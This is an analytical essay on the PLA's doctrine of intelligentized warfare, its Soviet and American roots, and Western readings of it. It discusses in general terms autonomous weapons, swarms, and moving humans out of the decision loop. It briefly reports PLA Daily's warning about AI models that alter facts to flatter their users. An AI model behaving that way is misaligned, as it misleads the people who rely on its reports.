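# China's concept of intelligentized warfare and the Western view of it as an AI revolution in military affairs

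## The idea of a military revolution, from Moscow to Washington and Beijing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects artificial intelligence to become as central to war as computers and networks are today. It calls this next form of war "intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*). Chinese military writers have argued since about 2016 that this change is coming, and China's 2019 defense white paper put the idea into official policy. Influential Western analysts have read it as a Chinese bid to lead a new "revolution in military affairs". Soviet officers developed the idea of such a revolution in the 1970s, and the Pentagon adopted it in the early 1990s. The PLA studied both versions before writing its own.

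A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a large, fairly sudden change in how armed forces fight. It happens when they combine new technology with new concepts for using it and new organizations built around it. The usual example is the period between the world wars. Several countries had tanks, radios and aircraft by 1939, but on land Germany did far more than France or Britain to rethink its operations and reorganize its army around them, and it won quickly in 1940.

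The military-technical revolution (MTR) is the earlier Soviet term, which Soviet theorists applied from the 1970s to precision weapons, sensors and computerized command. It overlaps with the revolution in military affairs (RMA), though people usually associate MTR with technology alone and RMA with technology together with concepts and organization. Krepinevich's July 1992 Pentagon assessment, published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), already treated operational concepts and organizational change as part of an MTR. The name later changed to RMA, which also came from Soviet writing, because some readers kept equating the MTR with hardware.

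"Sudden" also needs qualifying, because Krepinevich defines a revolution by the size of the change and allows that the transition can take decades. Mechanized warfare took about a generation, and nuclear weapons and their doctrine took 10 to 15 years. In 1994 he added a rough yardstick, a gain in military effectiveness that is often tenfold or more. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010) quotes his definition with approval, but Krepinevich headed its publisher, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank in Washington. The paper also reports the dissent of the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who holds that none of the proposed definitions identifies any revolutionary period since 1918. He limits this claim to conventional war, so it excludes nuclear weapons.

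### The Soviet theory

Soviet planners in the 1960s needed to mass troops to break through NATO's line, but massed troops were an easy nuclear target. Their solution, according to the strategy scholar Dima Adamsky in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, was to arrange the army in successive waves, or echelons, reaching far back from the front. The first echelon would open breaches, and those behind would quickly close up and drive through, too near to NATO's own troops for NATO to use tactical nuclear weapons.

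This made the follow-on echelons the obvious target. From the mid-1970s, microprocessors, lasers and better sensors gave the United States conventional weapons that could find targets well behind the front. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined several such projects under the name Assault Breaker. The US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and a parallel NATO plan, Follow-on Forces Attack, both aimed to wreck the second echelon before it reached the fighting. Warsaw Pact defense ministers in the early 1980s considered these conventional weapons more ominous than any nuclear development of the time.

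Adamsky shows that the Soviet theory was only partly a reaction to that threat. Soviet theorists had declared a new revolution by the mid-1970s, before AirLand Battle existed, based on their reading of history. They held that motor vehicles and aircraft had brought the century's first military revolution, and that nuclear weapons and missiles had brought the second. To them, microelectronics, guided weapons and automated command now looked like the start of a third. NATO's plans, which Soviet journals covered closely from 1978, gave the theorists a concrete example to reason from.

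The theorists reasoned roughly that an army able to see and strike the whole depth of the enemy's deployment at once would no longer have to fight through the front first. A defender with the same weapons could hit the attacker on the march instead of waiting for the attack, so the difference between offense and defense would fade. Precise conventional strikes could also take over tasks that planners had reserved for tactical nuclear weapons. The theorists assumed, to their later disadvantage, that both sides would acquire the new equipment at about the same rate, so whichever side worked out the concepts sooner would be ahead.

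The central concept was the reconnaissance-strike complex, a single system joining sensors, command computers and long-range precision weapons. Radars, aircraft and satellites find a target, such as a tank column moving up to the front. An automated command network passes the location to a weapon within range, which strikes before the column has moved on or hidden. The connection matters more than any one component because the attacker has only a short time to hit a mobile target after detecting it. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011) lists the parts the Soviets had in mind: missiles carrying guided submunitions, an airborne radar of the American Pave Mover type, and automated command and control. They called the equivalent system for shorter-range weapons, such as artillery, a reconnaissance-fire complex.

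Each side credited the idea to the other. The Soviet military dictionary listed the complex as a foreign term, and Soviet authors attributed it to the US armed forces. Adamsky notes that American specialists called it a purely Soviet invention.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, was the theory's main sponsor. His interest in conventional weapons grew partly out of his doubts about nuclear ones. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces eight years of his writings and finds that he argued more and more bluntly that a nuclear first strike could achieve nothing, because the victim would always keep enough warheads to retaliate. In 1983 he wrote that only the suicidal could gamble on one. In his best-known statement, published in the army newspaper *Red Star* on 9 May 1984, he said that new non-nuclear weapons would raise the destructive potential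 of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the theory but never put it into practice. In the Zapad-83 maneuvers, troops practiced commanding their own reconnaissance-strike complexes and fighting the enemy's, but Ogarkov conceded in the mid-1980s that there were not enough of the weapons. He had also fallen out with the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan and many other issues, and he lost his post in September 1984, four months after the *Red Star* statement. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the economy could not support the cost and the leadership did not want to pay it. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces linked reconnaissance, command and fire only in small local operations, though a guerrilla war was a poor test of a theory about large conventional battles.

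### The Pentagon takes up the idea

The CIA translated and circulated a major Soviet book on the subject as early as 1974. Its analysts later described the reconnaissance-strike complex accurately, but they did not believe the larger Soviet claim of a military revolution. In his chapter on the American case, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky quotes a forecast for the 1980s in which the analysts expected no new technology, or combination of technologies, to revolutionize warfare in the foreseeable future.

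The exception was the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon unit of about a dozen people under Andrew Marshall that compared American and rival forces over the long term. The office first used the Soviet writings to look for ways to compete with Moscow. Marshall recalled in his 2002 foreword to the assessment that reconnaissance-strike complexes evidently worried Moscow, so his office concluded that the United States should invest more in them and deepen the worry. He asked only later whether the Soviet theorists were right, and gave that question to Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army lieutenant colonel, around the time of the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War.

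The assessment that followed was a test only in a loose sense. Krepinevich drew on past revolutions, the Soviet texts, a recent war, and panels of experts who debated the question. There was very little classified data, and Marshall described the work as speculation about the future. The panels reached what Marshall called a consensus that the Soviet theorists were right and a period of major change had begun. Marshall later judged that the assessment had held up well, but he had commissioned it himself.

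Krepinevich put little weight on the American victory over Iraq. He wrote that a reconnaissance-strike complex may have first appeared there, but only as one element of the US force. The Americans needed almost six months to connect their systems, and then realized only a fraction of the potential. They struggled to find mobile missile launchers and to judge what their bombs had destroyed, and Iraq had neglected simple countermeasures. He compared the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which British tanks broke through the German line but could not hold the ground. By that analogy, the United States was somewhere in the early 1920s, with most of the work on concepts and organization still to do.

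The Pentagon adopted the idea quickly but gave less weight to the caution that came with it. Within a year or so, five task forces were studying the RMA, and in 1997 the Defense Department's main planning review endorsed it. Adamsky describes a "techno-euphoria" that overtook Marshall's insistence on doctrine and organization. The weapons did change. By CSBA's figures, about 8 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq were guided, compared with some 65 percent in 2003, when US and allied aircraft used roughly an eighth as many munitions in total. But the same paper acknowledges that these weapons mostly made old ways of fighting more efficient, and that nobody would know what the mature form of such warfare looked like until two sides had it. CSBA reported Watts's finding that the two-sided contest people had expected in the 1990s had still not arrived by 2011.

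### Technology in one country, theory in another

Adamsky's main finding is that the revolution's weapons and its theory developed separately. The United States built the weapons in the 1970s but took about a decade to see their implications, while the Soviet Union, which could not build them, saw the implications almost at once.

Adamsky explains this by strategic culture, meaning the habits of thought and organization that a country brings to war. In his account, American officers tended to break a problem into parts and fix the most immediate one, so they treated precision weapons only as a way to deal with the second echelon. Their long superiority in resources had given them little reason to theorize, and innovations came up from the separate services, with no central staff to combine them. The Soviets had such a staff, an established discipline of military science, and a 1930s theory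 of "deep operations" that needed only new equipment. Thousands of people in the General Staff and the academies did the kind of forecasting that a dozen people did under Marshall in Washington.

The institutional part of Adamsky's argument is persuasive, but the part about national styles of thinking is harder to check. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment thought in the "Soviet" manner, and calling it the exception that proved the rule, as Adamsky does, doesn't help his case. He also fairly reports the historian Azar Gat's objection that American and NATO doctrine developed at the same time as the Soviet theory and reflected more awareness of the change than this account implies. There is also a simpler explanation. Krepinevich thought the Soviet interest came partly from anxiety about a more advanced rival, and the side that expects to face a new weapon has good reason to think hard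 about where it leads.

### China's version

Stalin's army had structured, trained and equipped the PLA before Chinese officers took up the idea of a military revolution. *Learning from Russia*, a paper by the Berlin China research institute MERICS, argues against treating the United States as the only model for the PLA's reforms. Chinese officers read both Ogarkov and studies commissioned by Marshall's office. Many definitions of the RMA in Chinese journals of the 1980s and 1990s follow the Russian and American ones so closely that it is hard to tell what, if anything, they add.

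The American campaigns in the Gulf in 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999 made the subject urgent, and PLA writers drew two lessons from them. The first was that the United States could now wage what they called non-contact war, striking from too far away for the enemy to hit back. Major General Dai Qingmin observed that neither casualties nor captured territory had decided the outcome in Kosovo; Yugoslavia gave in without a ground invasion. The second lesson was that an army that depends on networks can lose them. In 2000, Dai advised a weaker force to seek local information superiority and to strike the enemy's command and sensor systems repeatedly, since a good network might survive a single blow.

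Soviet theorists had seen American technology mainly as a danger, but Wang Baocun, then a senior colonel and one of the leading Chinese writers on the RMA, called it "a chance of a lifetime" in the *PLA Daily* in April 1998. He argued that nuclear and stealth technologies are easy to keep secret, while information technology spreads through trade and civilian industry, where it also develops faster than in the armed forces. China could therefore absorb what others had invented and build up its civilian networks before extending the gains to the military. His evidence included the number of telephone lines the country had installed. The article names no weapon that China wanted, and since the PLA had an interest in keeping foreign technology flowing, public writing of this kind is an uncertain guide to its plans. Advocates of the new technology also had to argue against PLA officers attached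 to older doctrines, such as People's War, which meant absorbing an invader and wearing him down.

The advocates' view became the official one. China's 2004 defense white paper referred to an RMA with Chinese characteristics, with "informationalization" at its core. Informatized warfare (from *xinxihua*; some official English texts write "informationized") is the PLA's term for war organized around information technology and networks. It covers most of what Ogarkov and Krepinevich had described, with more emphasis on attacking the enemy's information and protecting one's own.

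The name also places intelligentized warfare in a sequence of forms of war, each with its own dominant technology. In PLA theory, it follows informatized warfare, which followed mechanized warfare, built on engines and armor. The sequence follows the Soviet practice of dividing military history into technological periods, except that it gives nuclear weapons no stage of their own. The expectation of a stage after informatized warfare also has a Soviet precedent. The Soviet and Russian writings that Krepinevich surveyed in 1992 described two phases, the first based on precision weapons and networks and the second on robotics, lasers and particle beams.

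## What the Chinese military means by intelligentized warfare

In informatized warfare, computers collect information and send it to the people who make decisions, whereas in intelligentized warfare AI would make some of the judgments and decisions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) drew this distinction in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of Chinese articles they conducted for CNA, an American defense research organization. They found that Chinese writers mostly describe intelligentized warfare by three features: AI and autonomous systems matter more than any other equipment, human and machine intelligence work together, and AI enters every military activity from command to logistics.

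Intelligentization (*junshi zhinenghua*) is the broader process of bringing AI into all parts of the armed forces, including work that may never involve combat, such as training and supply. A leader who calls for intelligentization is therefore not necessarily calling for autonomous weapons. The distinction is unclear in practice, because writers often use the two terms together and sometimes use "intelligentized warfare" to cover both.

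Most Chinese writings on intelligentized warfare give no strict definition. One of the few definitions that Pollpeter and Kerrigan found describes the wide use of AI in building up the armed forces, to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". That wording is broad enough to include software that schedules truck repairs.

Translation adds to the vagueness. *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and the ending *-hua* works like the English "-ize", so the Chinese term implies a process of change. "Intelligent warfare" loses that sense and can sound like war fought cleverly. "Smart warfare" recalls smart bombs, which belong to the previous stage. "Intelligentized" is awkward English but the standard rendering in Western scholarship, according to the translator's notes to *PLA Daily translation: reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Official English texts usually use "intelligent", so "intelligent"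 and "intelligentized" normally stand for the same Chinese word.

### The official record

On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, told the 19th Party Congress that the armed forces would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". China Daily translated this as "speed up development of intelligent military". The leader's report to the congress, which meets every five years, sets policy, so Xi's statement has more authority than the hundreds of articles that followed it.

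The government took up the idea in July 2019 in a defense white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The concept became known abroad through the English version's statement that war is evolving toward informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Alongside AI, the white paper lists quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things, according to The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019). The 2019 white paper used "intelligent" to describe war itself, while the previous one, from 2015, had used it for weapons. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* quotes the 2015 paper's description of equipment that was becoming "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned".

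The white paper's statement is still modest. Analysts at NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, read it as a hint that the PLA was aware of a new form of war. The white paper also acknowledges that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better information technology, and lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces. Sixteen months later, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan note, China's defense ministry announced that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization", which reflected either rapid improvement or a flexible standard.

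Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a Politburo study session on military modernization. He called on the PLA to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", develop its information networks further and "gradually build an intelligent military system". The English wording is from the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese summary, *Strengthen Political Guidance, Deepen Innovative Development* (2026), also uses *zhinenghua* here. The AI passage is one sentence long and follows a longer one on the Party's absolute leadership of the army and the fight against corruption. Xi set no date for the new system, and "gradually" is more cautious than the "accelerate" of 2017, though he was describing a finished system rather than the work of starting one.

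None of these three statements defines intelligentized warfare or explains how to fight it. Outsiders depend on textbooks and signed articles for that. The most important textbook is the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University. Mayer argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) that this edition made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marked a "decisive doctrinal turn". That description may be too strong for a university text. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who covered the same years, concluded that the PLA had not yet agreed on the concept's basic attributes.

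Signed articles in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and in the journal *China Military Science* are arguments, not doctrine, but Western readers easily mistake them for doctrine. The Washington Times (2026) presented an article on air warfare as "an internal Chinese military report", although *PLA Daily* had published it openly in September 2025. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the article, saw in it "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The institute has a point, since nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without approval. But the approved articles cannot all be doctrine, because some contradict each other on how much machines should decide.

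### How the theory works

Chinese writers treat data, algorithms and computing power as the bases of combat strength, much as earlier theorists treated armor and firepower. Of the 52 articles in the CNA survey, 31 discuss at least one of them. An army needs large amounts of data to train a program that recognizes, say, a tank under camouflage netting. It needs good algorithms to turn new sensor readings into a forecast of what the enemy will do, and enough computing power to finish the forecast before it is out of date. Without enough of any one of these, the other two are of little use. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top research institute, therefore devote much of their writing to calling for central databases with common formats.

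The main advantage PLA writers expect from AI is speed, which they explain with the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle sooner acts on fresher information and forces the other side to react. Networks already move information between the steps faster, and AI would shorten the steps themselves, including the decision. Some writers expect decisions in milliseconds or even nanoseconds, though the nanosecond figure is rhetoric, since a radio signal travels only about 30 centimeters in that time. Several also infer that such speed favors whoever strikes first, and one calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism".

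Chinese military writers expect unmanned systems to become the main fighting force as people make fewer of the decisions. They write most about swarms, in which thousands of cheap drones would attack together and force the defender to use up its expensive missiles. In other proposals, a larger craft carries the swarm to its target, or machines stay hidden near a port or strait, for example on the deep seabed, until someone activates them. Some writers argue instead that AI will make each unit so effective that armies will need fewer of them.

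The remaining mechanism is to attack the cognitive domain, meaning perception, judgment and will, which PLA writers treat as an area of combat alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Some consider it the most important one because war aims to change what people decide, and an enemy that loses the will to fight can be defeated without a battle. PLA writers suggest methods such as fabricating audio and images and planting false data in the enemy's command system. The more armies rely on machines for judgment, the more false data can distort their decisions.

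Cognitive attack is a loose category. One author's early example is a drone raid on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones, although the episode did not involve changing anyone's thinking. Some of the evidence is also very poor. Another author cites unnamed media reports that an American brain-control weapon made Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007 and that Russia has a "zombie gun". Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that newspaper articles of this kind may not match technical reality.

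### The commander as the bottleneck

A calculation with invented timings shows why speed raises the question of human control. Suppose a unit is hunting a mobile missile launcher, and a commander must approve each strike.

| Step | People do every step | Machines do all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the launcher | 12 min | 10 s |
| Send its location to headquarters | 3 min | 1 s |
| Choose a weapon and plan the strike | 10 min | 9 s |
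| Commander approves | 3 min | 3 min |
| Send the order and launch | 2 min | 10 s |
| Total | 30 min | 3 min 30 s |

The commander takes three minutes in both columns, which is 10 percent of the total time in the first and 86 percent in the second. Doubling the machines' speed again would save 15 seconds, while removing the commander from the process would save three minutes. An enemy that had removed its commander from the process would fire 30 seconds after starting.

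Some PLA writers expect combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, a point they call the battlefield singularity. The American analyst Elsa Kania, who used the phrase as the title of her 2017 report, traces it to writers such as Chen Hanghui, who wrote about it in 2016. In the example, combat reaches this point when the launcher can fire and drive off in less than three minutes. An author in the CNA sample similarly describes a battlefield that "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate and efficiently process".

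The argument is weaker for some weapons than for others. If the missile needs ten minutes to reach the launcher, removing the commander shortens the whole attack by less than a quarter. Three minutes matter far more in missile defense, electronic warfare or a fight between drones at close range. A commander can also decide in advance what the machines may attack and where.

Military writers in China and the United States describe these choices by the human's place in the loop. A human in the loop approves each machine action, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop plays no part.

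### What the CNA survey found

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched six Chinese outlets for articles containing "intelligentized warfare" and "military intelligentization", published between the day of Xi's speech in October 2017 and 1 December 2020. They sorted the resulting 52 articles by theme. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 percent of them, and more than a quarter had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences. The sample is a fair guide to what the PLA let its writers argue in public, but it is poor evidence of classified planning.

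Most of the writers want humans to stay in command, especially of strategic decisions such as when to start and stop fighting, but they disagree about how much of the rest machines should handle. One wants commanders at every level to make decisions personally and thinks full machine autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people choose targets and missions but leave reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment to the weapons.

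Many of the reasons come from Marxist and Maoist teaching, which holds that people, not weapons, decide wars. On this view, people design and manage even the most intelligent machines, and war remains a struggle to influence other people. Writers add that machines lack the creativity that let a poorly equipped PLA beat stronger enemies. One lists "indestructible political beliefs" among the human advantages. These convictions also suit the PLA as an institution, because it has long claimed political commitment as its edge over richer armed forces. Pollpeter and Kerrigan observe that this edge would shrink if machines did the fighting.

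A minority expect machines to replace people altogether because combat will become too fast and complex. Some foresee a reversal of roles, with humans supporting the machines' decisions. But the two groups overlap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same articles by Chai Shan, Li Minghai and He Lei both for the view that machines cannot replace human ingenuity or design and for predictions that machines will take over from people. Chai, Li and He probably saw no contradiction, because people can direct a war even if no one controls its individual engagements. Much of the majority seems to accept the same arrangement.

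The writers also acknowledged AI's weaknesses. It depends on electricity, networks and command centers, all of which an enemy can attack. False data or a good disguise can fool it, and its makers often cannot explain its errors. It performs poorly in situations outside its training, so a new weapon or tactic might defeat it. Eleven articles raised ethical problems, including the killing of civilians and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an autonomous weapon goes wrong.

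### The articles of 2026

By autumn 2026, PLA writers were treating intelligentized warfare as a near prospect rather than a distant one. *PLA Daily*'s *Military Rules Before Algorithms* (2026), published on 1 October, opens by observing that this form of war is beginning to appear. It warns that a technical advantage does not by itself produce fighting ability, because muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through organization, tactics and command. Krepinevich had made the same point to the Pentagon in 1992. Three weeks later, *PLA Daily*'s *Grasp the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026) drew on the Marxist classics, which can support either side of the argument about people and machines. It began with Engels, who held that new technology forces changes in ways of fighting, often against the commanders' will.

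In *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentized Track*, a *PLA Daily* article of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) makes more practical complaints than most of those in the CNA survey. He still insists that China has no choice but to race ahead, but he writes that some units with new equipment keep commanding by old habits and use intelligent platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. He adds that advanced machines are just scattered high-tech ornaments without connected data and trained people, and that systems that stay in laboratories and showrooms will never become combat power. He wants these systems tested in realistic training.

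In a more theoretical *PLA Daily* article that month, *Grasp the Characteristics of the Intelligentized Evolution of Combat Systems*, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) expect combat systems to evolve in three stages. AI first improves parts of the existing force, then requires command and units to be reorganized, and finally lets the whole system learn and adapt largely by itself. Humans move from in the loop to on the loop, and may eventually leave it. To address the bottleneck, they propose that commanders set the rules of engagement and the limits of delegated authority beforehand, so that many small "micro decision centers" can act on their own.

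The same authors call for checkpoints where a person reviews the machine's decision, and want the system to hand decisions to a human automatically whenever its confidence is low. Each checkpoint would bring back some of the delay that the rules were meant to remove, and the authors do not explain how to choose between speed and review in a fast engagement. Most writers from 2017–2020 also left this problem open.

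PLA writers have identified further weaknesses as the technology has changed. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* described AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat". Escalation has also become a more explicit concern. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how first strikes might escalate a war, but Sheng and his co-authors warn that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, cause misjudgments and damage strategic stability. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military researchers worry that American AI could locate those missiles for attack. This worry is closer to the Soviet theorists' anxiety than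 to Wang Baocun's "chance of a lifetime".

*China Military Science* has changed less. InternetUA's *Chinese Military Theorists Outline the Role of AI in Future Wars* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 Bloomberg report on the journal's new issue, and nearly all the ideas it describes would have fitted into the CNA sample. In the issue, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, president of the PLA's engineering university, recommends collecting huge amounts of battlefield data, using algorithms to find the best plans and using AI to automate decisions in real time. He expects cognitive warfare, rather than physical combat, to become the core of advanced fighting ability. A second article, by researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposes that commanders and machines cooperate more closely in making decisions.

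The PLA also still promises human control. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. The number of articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI, since articles on AI of any kind rose from 967 to 2,513. The counts also don't show whether officers believe the claim. Lim also notes that in January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, while *PLA Daily* continued to insist that no machine could replace such commanders.

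## The argument that China is leading an AI military revolution

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the most influential Western account of intelligentized warfare. It is at odds with *PLA Daily*'s assurances about human control, because Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US armed forces to let machines decide. She also argued that the PLA had become more ambitious. Since the 1990s it had built weapons to exploit weak points in American battle networks, but now it hoped to overtake the United States by changing the form of war, and it might have the means to do so. The report did not claim that China was already leading.

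Kania used public Chinese-language sources: official plans, articles by officers and academics, technical journals, patents and press reports. She also spoke to academics at PLA institutions. This method misses secret programs, and a press report of a breakthrough rarely contains enough technical detail to judge the claim. Kania acknowledges both limits and calls the analysis "somewhat speculative".

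The most senior official she cites is Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. In March 2017 Liu said that AI would change how units are organized, equipped and used, and would lead to a profound military revolution. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. He urged the PLA to *wandao chaoche*, or overtake on the bend, where the leader's speed on the straight counts for less. Liu's post gives his opinion weight, but it also gave him a stake in that opinion, because his commission guides military research.

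The phrase Liu used for a military revolution, *junshi geming*, can also mean "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). Some historians writing in English use "military revolution" for a change that transforms whole societies, as industrialization did, and "RMA" for a narrower change in how armed forces fight, such as the adoption of the tank. Kania uses the English terms interchangeably, and noted in an earlier article that the difference matters less to the PLA. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone which kind of change Liu expected.

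### AlphaGo and the war games

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars, but Kania found that this match had shaped its thinking about AI more than any war. *China Military Science* reported on a workshop about what the match meant for command. That August, the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the result as a sign of AI's "tremendous potential" in planning and command. One commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander.

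The comparison is weak because both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice against itself as often as its computers allow. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, often through reports that the enemy has tried to falsify. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite two PLA writers who make much the same objection. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found an argument that takes the analogy further. It holds that AI might predict future wars without studying past ones, just as AlphaZero, a later program, learned without any human games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of its game, and nobody has such rules for war.

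In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control sponsored a national war-game final at the PLA's National Defense University, where an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat the top human teams 7 to 1. How much the score means depends on the rules, since a game that rewards quick moves favors a computer even if its plans are poor. The PLA still had practical reasons to be interested. It has little combat experience and has to rely on simulations instead. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led its work on computerized war-gaming, wanted an artificial enemy for commanders to train against.

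Kania sorted the PLA's projects into five fields, roughly from the nearest to the most distant:

- Unmanned vehicles and missiles, including swarms. CETC, a state electronics company, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017.
- Intelligence analysis, such as software that examines satellite images or combines the data from several sensors.
- Information warfare, from detecting intruders in a network to working out how to jam an unfamiliar radar.
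- Simulation, war-gaming and training.
- Support for command decisions. By December 2015 a team at the National University of Defense Technology had given some units a planning system that the Chinese press called an "external brain".

Most of this list matched American priorities at the time. The PLA appeared to put more emphasis than the Pentagon on simulation and command.

### The case for a Chinese lead

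Put in order, Kania's argument runs like this:

1. AI will change the form of war.
2. China can equal or pass the United States in AI.
3. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces, will carry civilian advances to the PLA.
4. The PLA's command culture may favor machine decisions over human ones.
5. The PLA could therefore be the first to find the concepts that win the new kind of war.

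Nearly all the evidence that AI will change the form of war was prediction. A revolution ought to make some parts of informatized warfare obsolete, but Kania left the question of which parts for further research. Chinese opinion is also divided. *PLA Daily translation: reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports a common view that today's large models are only an enabling technology that improves existing weapons.

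Enthusiasts reply with a story that Takagi found in *PLA Daily*. Early in the twentieth century, London had 300,000 horses and no way to deal with their manure, until the car made the problem irrelevant. On this view, AI could do the same to many problems of conventional war. A new technology can have that effect, but the story gives no reason to think that AI will.

China's chances of catching up looked good in 2017. In July the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Chinese researchers had published more deep-learning papers than Americans since 2014, and Chinese teams had dominated the main computer-vision contest two years running. But Kania reported that China lagged in AI chips and had about 50,000 people in AI jobs, compared with 850,000 in the United States. The job figures come from LinkedIn,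 which probably undercounts Chinese workers. She concluded that the United States was still ahead but unlikely to keep a decisive lead. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote a US national commission that similarly warned in 2021 that China could become the world's AI leader "within the next decade".

China's huge stock of data, which Kania counts among its advantages, is less useful to the PLA than it seems. A program can't learn to recognize an American destroyer on radar from shopping records and street-camera footage. Kania also expected the PLA to struggle to collect data on its own forces, and even more on an opponent's.

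From early 2017, Xi himself headed the commission that directed military-civil fusion, and there were examples of it in practice. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had held a license to do business with the PLA since 2014, and a serving PLA major general, Li Deyi, chaired the national AI association and worked on self-driving cars. But Kania wrote that practice often fell far short of the policy. The PLA tended to buy from the state defense industry, private companies had trouble meeting its standards, and some might not want its business. Some civilian technology is easy to adapt for military use. Intelligence officers can use ordinary machine translation, and software for self-driving cars can steer military trucks, but other programs need retraining on military data.

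The United States had a similar problem, since some technology companies did not want to work for the Pentagon. Any Chinese advantage here depends on how often the PLA fields what Chinese companies invent. Much of the evidence in 2017 came from joint laboratories, which are an early step toward fielding.

### Mistrusted officers and trusted machines

Kania argues that the PLA's command culture might encourage automation. PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at high levels, and information technology has made this tendency worse. In "skip-echelon command", a senior officer uses the network to bypass intermediate levels and direct a small unit personally. Leaders who distrust their subordinates this much might prefer a machine, which is faster and has no political motives. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, predicted that "authoritarian regimes who believe people are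 weaknesses in the machine" would move toward full automation.

The same habit can also make the PLA less willing to automate decisions, because commanders who won't let their subordinates decide may not let a program decide either. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (June 2017), Kania suggested that the PLA's organization might free it from American worries about keeping humans in the loop. By November she had added the counterargument and thought an early move to full autonomy was unlikely. She also saw a political obstacle, because the Party would not welcome a machine that might challenge its authority. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, one calling it corrupt.

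Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles provides a more direct test of whether the PLA sees AI as a substitute for poor officers. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for officers' shortcomings: some cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. None of the articles suggested AI as a remedy for such failings. This is modest evidence because the sample is small, and an officer might hesitate to tell readers of *PLA Daily* that software should replace them. But the subject is not taboo, since Chinese military publications discuss the five incapables openly.

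Later articles also count against Kania's point. Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a *PLA Daily* article calling for people to plan and AI to carry out the plan under human oversight. In *Can China Build World Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 Hudson Institute essay, Takagi expects the PLA to use AI for now in information processing and autonomous weapons and to leave complex decisions to people. Autonomous weapons are a large exception to this reliance on human decisions.

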